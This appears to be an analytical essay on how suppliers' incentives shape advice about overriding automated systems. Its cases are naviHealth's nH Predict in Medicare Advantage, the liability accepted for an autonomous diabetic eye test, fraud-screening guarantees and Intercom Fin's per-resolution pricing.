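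A shorter stay can still be better for the patient. Nursing homes have long had the opposite incentive, to keep patients for as long as someone will pay. Most people would also rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Optum executives reported in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20% on each episode of care, but that figure doesn't show how much of the care was unnecessary.

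### The targets

In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a goal of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, according to internal documents that STAT obtained. In 2023 it tightened the goal to less than 1%. The goal applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If nH Predict allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay about 101 days between them, so one patient could stay an extra week if others left early.

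The 1% target for 2023 could have been easier to meet than the 3% target for 2022, depending on what naviHealth counted in 2022, though former employees experienced the change as a tightening. The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", meaning patients who soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2022 document did not mention them. Suppose ten patients are each predicted to stay ten days, and one returns to hospital after two. The other nine can use 99 days under the 1% target if short stays count, but fewer than 93 under the 3% target if they don't. Counting short stays also meant that a patient's quick return to hospital improved the case manager's figures.

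A 1% target is also very narrow for one person's caseload. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, its typical prediction is 17 days, and individual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of a week. A case manager with 50 patients a month would then miss the 1% target in about 43% of months by chance alone. Across tens of thousands of patients, chance would have little effect, so it matters whether naviHealth applied the target to individuals. A spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. But the 2023 document listed it among a case manager's own goals, and a staff presentation showed monthly results against it.

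Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, in a case known as *Lokken*. Barrows and Hagood (2023), in *Class Action Complaint*, sued Humana in Kentucky a month later. Both suits allege that the insurers used nH Predict in place of doctors. The evidence for the main claims about staff varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth set targets of 3% and then 1% | Internal documents | The target is one of several measures |
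| Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal | Former employees' accounts | Staff reviews consider a wide variety of factors |
| Humana worked with naviHealth to set the 1% target | Barrows and Hagood's allegation, citing a STAT article that does not report it | Humana denies using nH Predict for adverse decisions |

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only former employee who spoke under her own name about losing her job. She said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. Her account supports the claim that the target mattered, but it can't show that missing the target alone was enough to get someone fired.

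### What the human decides

UnitedHealth says that physicians make every decision to deny care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. It says a coordinator can approve more days but cannot deny them. If the coordinator is unsure whether Medicare's criteria cover the care, a medical director reviews the case individually, without relying on nH Predict.

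Humana similarly says it keeps a human in the loop. After Barrows and Hagood sued, it said it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve requests, and that only physician medical directors issue denials. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana denied using nH Predict to make adverse decisions.

Even if these replies are true, the target could still shorten stays, because it affects the coordinator's decision before a physician sees the case. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days, and on day 15 the coordinator thinks the patient will need to stay a week longer than that. Approving the extra week would count seven days against the coordinator's target. Referring the case to a medical director would count none unless the director approves them. The director may then review the file properly and deny a borderline case that the coordinator would have approved. A qualified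 person would have made each decision, but the target would have given the coordinator a reason to refer the case instead of approving the week.

UnitedHealth says coordinators also use nH Predict to help set review dates, but make the final decision using their clinical judgement. Former staff told STAT that naviHealth directed them to time reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date predicted. They also said managers challenged attempts to extend stays and questioned whether staff who kept trying needed retraining. This resembles how RealPage's advisors reviewed refusals.

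Some evidence suggests that the predictions reached physicians too. In Walter's case, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that the tool plays no part in coverage decisions, but it is a single case from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought the company. In 2021, a supervisor told staff that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of that complaint and trains its reviewers to read everything. A physician who signs a denial after a hurried review risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the effects of a target that somebody else set.

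In one training document, naviHealth told case managers that if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, they should point out that the prediction was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The question is a good one, because an override is worthwhile only if someone knows something the prediction missed. NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out such evidence. But the case manager judging the answer had a performance goal that was easier to meet if the patient left.

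### The "90% error rate"

Barrows and Hagood allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which critics often describe as nH Predict's "90% error rate". The same complaint says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win at least 180. The other 99,800 denials could all be correct or all be wrong, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. The appealed cases are a poor guide to the rest because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a relative with time to fight the denial.

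The footnote for the 0.2% figure cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mainly cover people too young for Medicare, so the figure doesn't describe these patients. In 2022, Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the end of rehab coverage. If that were 0.2% of all such denials, insurers would have issued over 113 million of them, in a programme with about 31 million members.

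A denial may also be reversed for reasons other than an error by the tool. Barrows and Hagood's side alleges that Humana pays some claims late in the appeals process to avoid further scrutiny, and an insurer might do that even if it thought the denial was right. But a failed appeal doesn't prove that a denial was correct. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay the full bill for her treatment, almost $40,000.

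To measure nH Predict's accuracy, researchers would need to compare its predictions with how long patients needed care, including patients who never appealed. Even a very accurate prediction could lead to wrongful denials if staff treated an average as a limit.

### Medicare's rule and the changes at naviHealth

Since January 2024, the US Medicare agency has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. Insurers may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not "fully established" and medical evidence supports the insurers' criteria.

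This would stop a physician from copying the predicted date onto a denial. It would do less about a coordinator who refers more cases to physicians to meet a performance target, since each patient would still get an individual review.

NaviHealth relaxed some of its practices shortly before the rule took effect. UnitedHealth says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using nH Predict to review requests for admission. In November, naviHealth told frontline reviewers that they no longer had to send requests for certain groups of patients, including most permanent nursing home residents, straight to a physician. Staff said physicians usually denied those requests. NaviHealth attributed the November change to an internal review and said it was unrelated to federal scrutiny, but the change came two months before federal audits began.

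Former employees also linked the earlier tightening to a change in incentives. One said that before Optum took over, the prediction was a tool for anticipating a length of stay, and afterwards "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". The purchase gave naviHealth's owner a larger share of the savings. It also brought in many new clinical staff, whom Optum wanted to train to a common standard, so the rules might have become stricter anyway. Still, the advice changed soon after the incentive did, and in the direction that paid the owner more. This is stronger evidence that incentives shaped the advice than there is in the RealPage or Epic cases.

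Denial rates are weaker evidence. A 2024 Senate report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth in 2019. Humana's denial rate for such care in 2022 was 16 times its overall rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. But the Senate report concentrates on requests for admission, while the 1% target concerned patients already admitted. It also covers rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare again in July, contrasting its claims that it had made approvals less burdensome with new findings from federal inspectors.

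### The lawsuits

In February 2025, the judge in *Lokken* ruled that federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims. The two that survived concern a promise in UnitedHealthcare's plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The remaining dispute is therefore about who made the decisions, not whether the denials were medically right. A coordinator with a 1% target is still clinical staff, so UnitedHealth might have kept its promise as written even if the target influenced the outcome. The plaintiffs' claim for breach of good faith may suit that problem better.

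The Kentucky case is somewhat broader. In August 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed four claims but let those for breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, including that a patient, Sharon Merkley, received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal.

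UnitedHealth tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering in *Lokken* to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

- what the developers wanted nH Predict to do, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions
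- how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth
- how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool

These records could show whether staff lost pay or jobs for missing the target, and whether managers became stricter after the purchase. They are less likely to show how accurate the predictions were, because the court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules or source code. The court also refused the plaintiffs' request for the companies' overall revenue and profits.

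The two sides have since argued about money. The plaintiffs say in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for plans that promised decisions by clinicians. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add the defence that courts may not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. It filed an amended answer in September, when the plaintiffs' expert evidence for a class action was due. The Humana case was moving more slowly. Both sides were still producing documents in May, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026), and the filings through July in Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v. Humana, Inc* were mostly about scheduling.

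## Suppliers that pay for errors: eye screening and fraud screening

If nH Predict underestimates how long a patient needs to stay in a nursing home, the patient is likely to bear the consequences. A few suppliers have agreed to pay for some of their systems' errors, which should in theory improve their override advice. The maker of a test for diabetic eye disease has accepted liability for the test's results, and some suppliers of fraud screening repay online shops for fraudulent orders that the screening approved.

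### An eye test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should.

Digital Diagnostics, an Iowa company formerly called IDx, sells a test for retinopathy that a family doctor's clinic can carry out during an ordinary visit. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the software checks whether the four pictures are good enough. After three failed attempts, the patient gets drops to widen the pupils and the staff member tries again. Once the pictures are good enough, the software looks for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and reports within seconds whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. If it has, the patient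 should see an eye specialist. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that no specialist has to interpret the pictures first, either at the clinic or remotely.

The FDA authorised the test, now called LumineticsCore, in April 2018 under the name IDx-DR. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Digital Diagnostics advertises "autonomous diagnoses" without the need for physician oversight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes the test more modestly, as a way to find patients who need a specialist. The specialist checks every positive result that leads to a visit, but normally nobody checks a negative one.

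### How accurate is it?

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software at ten primary care sites, which in 2017 enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who photographed the patients' eyes had never done so before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and retinal scans of the same patients. Three specialist readers graded the photographs without knowing the software's results.

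The researchers could compare the two for 819 patients:

| | Software detected disease | Software did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had more than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Patient did not | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After statistical adjustments, the researchers reported that the software caught 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form. About 4% of the patients it cleared had the disease. That share would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients.

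These results support advice against having family doctors recheck the pictures. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, even ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but a family doctor would be unlikely to do better. The trial did not test whether having a specialist review the negative results would catch many of the 25 missed cases, or whether it would be worth the cost.

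The researchers say the software beat a target of 85% for catching disease, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 82%. The formal statistical test used a lower threshold of 75%, which the software comfortably exceeded. Even if it had been wrong about all 40 patients who lacked a complete expert grading, it would have caught 80.7% of cases, still above that threshold.

IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial. But an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until the data were final, so the company had little opportunity to adjust the software or pick favourable results.

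### What the company promises

Most suppliers of clinical software leave liability with the clinician. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

In Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, by contrast, Abràmoff says that developers of autonomous AI should assume liability for its output and that the company has been "practicing" this for years. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* confirms that the manufacturer assumes liability by contract and calls the arrangement exceptional.

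The promise also helps the company sell the test. A family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph has good reason not to accept liability for one, and a clinic that had to pay a specialist to check every picture would have little reason to buy the software. The company told the trade group AdvaMed (2026) that it had obtained a billing code for autonomous AI, which helps the test pay for itself. The company therefore profits from telling clinics that they don't need a specialist to review the images. But its advice is more credible because it accepts liability for the test's mistakes.

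A company that accepts liability may still not have to pay for every error. The software missed 25 of 198 cases in a trial that the company funded and published, so a missed case does not show that the software was defective. A patient who loses their sight after a false negative may still have to prove a defect, not just that the test gave the wrong answer. In his statement, Abràmoff does not specify what the patient must prove, whether payments are capped, or who covers the doctor's legal costs.

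The promise concerns the system's output, and some harms would be difficult to blame on that output. The test does not look for other eye diseases. In the trial, it gave a negative result to 6 of the 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma and to 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. Any of them could have taken the result to mean that their eyes were healthy. A patient might also be harmed by never seeing the specialist after a correct positive result.

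### What the doctor can still override

Clinic staff do not need to interpret the pictures, but they still make several decisions, including whom to test. The FDA authorised the test only for people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters (specks that drift across the field of view). If a clinic tests people whom the authorisation or the trial excluded, the trial provides little evidence of how accurate the test will be, and the company would have a reason to dispute liability.

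A doctor can also refer a patient despite a negative result, for example because the patient mentions new floaters. The software did not have that information, and seeing a specialist is a small burden compared with losing an eye. Ignoring a positive result is much harder to justify, because 73% of the patients with positive results in the trial had the disease. If the doctor does not refer such a patient, the company can reasonably say that its test worked and the doctor caused any resulting harm.

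Clinics also need a plan for patients who get no result. In the trial, the software rejected the pictures of 33 patients even after repeated attempts, and 10 of those patients had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic that treated "insufficient quality" as reassurance would miss those 10, even though the software had not given a wrong diagnosis.

Accepting liability for missed disease gives the company a reason to make the test refer patients on weaker signs of disease. The company might have to pay for a missed case, while patients, insurers and specialists bear the burden of an unnecessary referral. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that a specialist examines everyone who is referred, so a false alarm should not lead to unnecessary treatment. But each one still takes up an appointment, and the trial produced 65. The trial limited this incentive by also setting a target for correctly clearing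 healthy patients and fixing the software's threshold in advance.

### The doctors' view of liability

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants developers of autonomous AI systems that screen, diagnose or treat patients to carry insurance and accept liability in their agreements with users. Its 2019 policy, reprinted in AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), starts from the principle that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm, which is close to Shavell's economic argument. For these autonomous systems, the AMA says that is the developer. If an organisation requires doctors to use an AI system in a way that stops them from limiting harm, the AMA says the organisation should be liable.

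These are the AMA's positions rather than current law, which it is trying to change. In November 2026, it called for federal and state legislation to protect doctors who use AI products as intended and to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, Bettelheim reports. A framework it released in October also targets suppliers' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses can make the customer cover a supplier's legal losses. The AMA argues that doctors should not be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when much of its development and use is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Elish makes the same complaint about moral crumple zones, though the AMA's members would also save money if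 someone else paid for errors.

The AMA's policy on overrides fits this test less well. It says that, with few exceptions, a qualified human should be able to override an AI system's medical output, and it defines that human as a doctor who could provide the same service without AI. A family doctor who cannot diagnose retinopathy from a photograph would not qualify. Unless the AMA treated the test as an exception, a clinic would need a specialist for each screening, which would defeat the test's purpose.

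In June 2026, the AMA adopted further policies stating that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. AI tools must work at the treating physician's direction, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. This could weaken the AMA's case on liability, because if a doctor can overrule every result, a developer can argue that the doctor made the final decision. The licence in the Alabama case contains the same argument.

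### How fraud guarantees work

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may have to go to court to establish liability. A fraud guarantee is simpler, because a supplier that approves a fraudulent order has already promised to repay the shop.

When someone uses a stolen card online, the cardholder can dispute the payment. The bank then takes the money back from the merchant. This is called a chargeback. The merchant has usually sent the goods by then, so it loses those too. Fraud-screening software estimates the risk of each order and recommends whether to approve or decline it.

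Riskified, which supplies fraud-screening software, guarantees the orders it approves against chargebacks and charges a percentage of their value, according to the consultancy Bain. Signifyd sells a similar guarantee. Bain suggests judging such pricing by who carries the risk of poor quality. Under these guarantees, the supplier carries the risk of fraud on approved orders.

The merchant can still disagree with the supplier, and who pays then depends on which way it disagrees:

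| | Merchant ships the order | Merchant cancels the order |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier approved it | Merchant pays the fee, and the supplier repays a fraud loss | Merchant loses the sale and may still owe the fee |
| Supplier declined it | Merchant keeps any profit and bears any fraud loss | Merchant has no sale and no fraud loss |

The lower left cell reflects that the guarantee covers approved orders, so a merchant that ships a declined order does so at its own risk unless the contract also covers declined orders. The fee on a cancelled order also depends on the contract. Overriding an approval costs slightly more if the merchant owes the fee once the supplier approves the order rather than once the order ships.

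### Good orders that the supplier refuses

Suppose an order sells for $100 and the goods cost the merchant $80. If the order is genuine, the merchant gains $20. If it is fraudulent, the merchant loses the $80 of goods. With a probability of fraud p, and without a guarantee, its average gain in dollars is

20 × (1 − p) − 80 × p = 20 − 100p

The merchant gains on average as long as the chance of fraud is below 20%. A supplier that charges $1 and repays the full $100 has an average gain of

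1 − 100p

It gains only when the chance of fraud is below 1%. (Both formulas ignore bank charges and the cost of screening.) Between 1% and 20%, a supplier that looks only at its own profit on each order will decline orders that the merchant would gain from shipping:

| Chance of fraud | Merchant's average gain if it ships without cover | Supplier's average gain if it approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $19.50 | $0.50 |
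| 5% | $15 | −$4 |
| 15% | $5 | −$14 |
| 25% | −$5 | −$24 |

When an order has a 5% chance of fraud, declining it serves the supplier's interests but not the merchant's. If the merchant ships 100 such orders, it can expect to earn $1,900 on the 95 genuine ones and lose $400 on the five fraudulent ones, for a net gain of $1,500. If it cancels them all, it gives up that gain and turns away 95 honest customers.

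How much the merchant and supplier disagree depends on the merchant's profit margin. The merchant should ship an order when the chance of fraud is lower than its margin as a share of the price, while the supplier wants to approve it when the chance is lower than its fee as a share of the price. With a 1% fee, an electronics shop with a 3% margin and its supplier disagree only about orders with a 1–3% chance of fraud. A perfume shop with a 60% margin would gain from shipping almost everything that is not obviously fraudulent. Following advice to accept every decline could therefore cost the perfume shop far more than the electronics shop.

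Shipping every declined order can also lose money. Suppose the supplier declines 100 orders, of which 70 have a 5% chance of fraud and 30 have a 60% chance. On average, shipping the first 70 earns $1,050 and shipping the other 30 loses $1,200, so a merchant that ships all 100 loses $150. To ship only the 70 profitable orders, the merchant needs to know the risk of each one. A "decline" alone doesn't provide this, because it might mean that the order is probably fraudulent or only that the supplier does not want to insure it for $1.

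### What narrows the gap

Real suppliers don't have to make money on every order, because they cover many orders at once. Suppose a merchant sends 1,000 orders worth $100 each. The chance of fraud is 0.1% for 900 of them and 3% for the other 100. If the supplier approves all 1,000, it collects $1,000 in fees and expects to repay $390, leaving $610. Profits on the safe orders more than cover the losses on the risky ones. With enough merchants, one expensive fraud also makes little difference to the supplier's total profit.

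Pooling lets the supplier cover losses on the risky orders, but that alone gives it no reason to approve them. If it declines all 100, it collects $900, expects to repay $90 and keeps $810, which is $200 more than if it approves them.

Competition can provide one. If the merchant would leave for a rival that approves more orders, the supplier is better off keeping $610 than losing the account. This works only if the merchant notices that it is losing good orders and can switch fairly cheaply. A merchant that compares suppliers only on their fees and on the fraud it has to pay for will not notice the lost orders.

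A contract can also promise a minimum approval rate. If the supplier in this example promises to approve 95% of orders, it has to accept 50 of the risky ones. Those 50 orders cost the supplier $100 in total, on average, while a merchant that would otherwise have cancelled them gains $950 after fees. Both would be better off if the merchant paid the supplier somewhat more for the promise.

The supplier could keep such a promise and still refuse the orders that matter most to the merchant. At the same 3% risk and 1% fee, approving a $20 order costs the supplier an average of $0.40, compared with $2 for a $100 order. The supplier can therefore meet a target based on the number of orders more cheaply by approving small ones and refusing large ones. A target based on the total value of orders would make this harder. The supplier would also want protection against a sudden wave of fraud, because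 it could otherwise have to approve orders it knew were probably fraudulent.

The supplier could also charge more for risky orders. It could charge $6 to cover an order with a 5% chance of fraud and expect to make $1. The merchant would then earn $14 for certain, instead of an average of $15 with some risk of losing $80. A small shop might prefer the guarantee, while a large one could save money by accepting the risk itself.

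A guarantee also weakens the merchant's incentive to prevent fraud. In the example with a $1 fee, the merchant earns $19 from an approved order whether or not it is fraudulent. The merchant therefore gains nothing from stopping an order that an employee finds suspicious, even though the supplier could lose $100. The supplier therefore has reason to welcome well-informed cancellations of orders it has approved, and it could encourage them by waiving the fee.

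A merchant that cancels an order, like a bank that blocks a payment, seldom learns whether it was genuine. With a guarantee, the merchant's fraud losses could fall almost to zero while it turned away more and more good customers. It can check for wrongly declined orders by shipping a small random sample of declined orders at its own risk, leaving out the most suspicious, and waiting for any disputes. If only 10 of 200 sampled orders with a 20% margin turned out to be fraudulent, the merchant should probably ship many more orders like them.

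## Customer-service agents paid for each resolved query

A supplier that offers a fraud guarantee loses money when it approves a fraudulent order. Many suppliers of customer-service AI take a smaller risk, earning nothing when their system fails to resolve a query. Under this outcome-based pricing, the supplier charges for each defined result instead of for each employee who uses the software.

Outcome-based pricing is rare in most kinds of software. Bain found that only about 10% of companies with a separate charge for AI base it on outcomes, and that customer support was the one category where the practice had taken hold. A Gartner analyst told CIO Dive that 19% of services buyers use such arrangements, and called the recent growth "more buzz than reality".

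The supplier's customer is the business that buys the AI agent, and the agent's users are the people who contact that business. If a user asks where a parcel is, reads the agent's answer and leaves, the supplier earns a dollar or two. If the user asks for a person instead and the agent transfers the case, which is called escalation, the supplier usually earns nothing.

### When Fin charges

Fin answers queries by chat, email, phone and messaging apps. Its maker, Intercom, has renamed itself Fin and now belongs to Salesforce, which completed the $3.6 billion purchase in September 2026. The company says Fin resolves 76% of queries on average without a human (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*).

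Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for Fin, according to the product's pricing page. A query counts as resolved if the user confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Intercom assumes that the answer worked. Businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software pay at least $49 a month, which covers 50 resolutions, so a business with only five resolutions that month pays almost $10 for each.

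Some of the rules protect the business. It pays at most once per conversation, however many questions the user asks. It pays nothing if the user asks for a person, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the user ignored. If the user returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom reverses the charge, even in a later billing period. But Intercom does not reverse the charge if the user phones the business instead or goes to a competitor.

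Other rules favour Intercom. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page in the company's help centre, says the business still pays if an employee joins uninvited after Fin has given an answer. The business pays even when the user has asked for human help, if it has set Fin to collect information before a handover and the user goes silent at that stage. Intercom says a phone call counts as an outcome as long as the caller asks a question and gets at least one answer before the call ends.

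A user who leaves in frustration therefore costs the business the same $0.99 as a satisfied one, as Intercom openly says. Suppose 1,000 users contact a business and Fin answers 600 of them correctly. Of the other 400, 300 ask for a person and 100 give up. The table compares this with two changes that would raise Intercom's income:

| | Problem solved | User gives up | User asks for a person | Intercom earns | Reported resolution rate |
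|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 100 | 300 | $693 | 70% |
| Fin gives better answers | 700 | 75 | 225 | $767 | 77.5% |
| Users find it harder to reach a person | 600 | 200 | 200 | $792 | 80% |

In this example, Intercom gains more by obstructing users than by improving Fin, at least until the business notices. That may take time, because the reported resolution rate is highest in the last row. There is no evidence that Intercom has done this, and a supplier that did would risk losing the account.

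### Two ways to hand over the same case

On 12 March 2026, Intercom began charging for some handovers from Fin, its customer-service agent, to staff. A business can give Fin procedures, or step-by-step instructions for a type of case, such as a disputed payment. When Fin completes a procedure that ends in a handover, the business pays $0.99. Handovers triggered by escalation rules that the business sets for its whole account are free, because Intercom regards them as a "safety net" rather than a result the business designed.

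Suppose a shop wants an employee to approve every refund above $500. It could put that instruction in its refund procedure or in a workspace escalation rule. An employee makes the decision either way, but for 1,000 refunds the procedure costs $990 and the workspace rule costs nothing.

The procedure may be worth the money if Fin does useful work before the handover. In TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, the analyst Craig Durr describes an AI agent that verifies the user and finds the order, leaving the employee with a two-minute job instead of a 15-minute one. If staff cost $30 an hour, the 13 minutes saved are worth $6.50. A procedure that only collects an order number might save 30 seconds, worth $0.25. At that wage, Fin has to save about two minutes to cover the charge.

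Before March, Intercom earned $0.99 if Fin handled a refund alone and nothing if Fin prepared the refund for an employee to approve. It now earns the same fee in both cases, so it has less reason to push businesses to automate risky decisions completely. But the new charge is less closely tied to results, because Intercom earns it when Fin completes the procedure, even if the employee then can't solve the user's problem.

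Intercom changed its advice on full automation when it changed its pricing. Its chief technology officer wrote in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that "solving a customer problem with full automation isn't always appropriate". This is sensible, but Intercom published it on the day it started to earn money from partial automation. Intercom says it made the change because Fin could now handle more complex cases, some of which businesses wanted an employee to confirm. Since the product, pricing and advice changed together, the timing does not show which change caused the others.

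For sales enquiries, a handover can earn Intercom ten times as much as a resolution. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential buyer meets the business's criteria and passes them on, and $0.99 when Fin decides that they don't. If Fin applied the criteria too loosely, Intercom would earn more and the sales staff would waste time on poor leads.

### Charging for an uninvited override

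The rule about staff who join uninvited led to a long argument on Intercom's customer forum in 2025. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest (2025) wrote on behalf of a company that makes photography equipment for theme parks and museums. When equipment failed, Fin sometimes gave venues useless steps to try. Visitors might be queuing, so the company's staff stepped in at once. Intercom counted the cases as resolved by Fin and charged for them, because the venues had not yet asked for a person.

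The staff could have avoided the charge only by waiting while the venue tried the wrong steps. The problem was worse when a server failed and many venues wrote in at once. An override is worthwhile in such cases because the staff knew the cause and Fin did not, but each reply cost the company about a dollar. The company was still right to reply, since a dollar matters less than angering a client, but the charge discouraged good overrides and made Fin look more successful than it was.

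According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule to stop businesses from cheating. Without it, a business could let Fin answer a question correctly, have an employee send a quick message before the user confirmed, and pay nothing. Doing this after 1,000 correct answers would save $990, less the cost of sending the messages. Another forum member suggested that Intercom could waive the charge when staff step in, and investigate accounts where this happens unusually often.

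At least one rival, Zendesk, took that risk. In August 2025, a Zendesk employee explained in *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that the company charged for a query handled by one of its AI agents for email and web forms only if staff sent no public reply within 72 hours. A business could have avoided paying by replying to everyone within that time, but Zendesk evidently thought the rule was workable.

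Intercom's employees first advised bosbeest to improve the company's documentation, and later suggested showing a banner during outages or switching Fin off. On 18 May, one employee agreed that stepping in was good judgement, "not something to be penalized". Three days later, Intercom announced at a product event that a reply from staff would cancel the charge.

The announcement was wrong, and Intercom retracted it on the forum within two weeks, saying that the charge still applied unless the user had asked for more help. bosbeest replied that the promise had appeared on a huge slide beside the chief product officer. Intercom apologised, and under its current rules it still charges when staff step in without the user asking.

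Before the retraction, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025) reported on the company's recent cases. Fin had taken part in 40 tickets over four weeks, and Intercom marked 16 (40%) as resolved. bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5%, although bosbeest gave the figure as 12.5%. At $0.99 each, the 16 resolutions would cost $15.84, or $2.26 for each of the 7 that Fin solved.

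This small sample from one customer is a poor guide to Fin's performance elsewhere. The company's queries were unusually difficult, and the person who judged them was already in a dispute with Intercom.

Other customers on the forum found the charge less of a problem. One had asked its staff not to step in until users asked for a person, so that it could see where Fin failed and correct the underlying material. It kept its most valuable users away from Fin in the meantime. The business was trying to improve Fin, not to save $0.99, but its approach left the remaining users to deal with Fin's early mistakes.

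Intercom's support team told bosbeest in May 2025 that the company was also phasing out its "That helped" and "Talk to Human" buttons. Without a "Talk to Human" button, some users may not realise they can reach a person. But under the current rules, a follow-up question also counts as a request for more help, so users can prevent the charge without explicitly asking for a person. The change could therefore have raised or lowered Intercom's income.

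### Advice that costs the supplier money

Some of Intercom's escalation advice reduces its own income. Fin escalates by default if a user asks for a person or seems frustrated, and Intercom does not charge for these escalations. On its pricing page, Intercom also recommends that businesses add their own escalation rules, so that fewer frustrated users leave and have their queries counted as resolved. On another help page, it suggests telling Fin to "route to a human agent without further clarification attempts" if a user repeats a question more than twice or expresses frustration.

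If 50 of every 1,000 users would otherwise leave in frustration, a rule that caught them all would cost Intercom $49.50. The business would spend some staff time and get a chance to keep those users. The advice is good for the business and probably for Intercom, which would lose far more if the business cancelled its contract.

Businesses also have a good deal of control over handovers. Perrott explains in *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* that they can choose whether Fin offers a handover or makes one immediately. According to Fin's training course, a business may decide to always send some types of conversation to its staff. A supplier interested only in earning its next $0.99 fee would be unlikely to teach this.

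Suppliers also argue that outcome-based pricing gives them better incentives than charging per seat, or for each employee who uses the software. According to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, a supplier that depends on per-seat income loses money if its AI works well, because the business then needs fewer support staff. The reasoning is sound, though Sierra has an interest in it because it sells customer-service agents and has no per-seat income.

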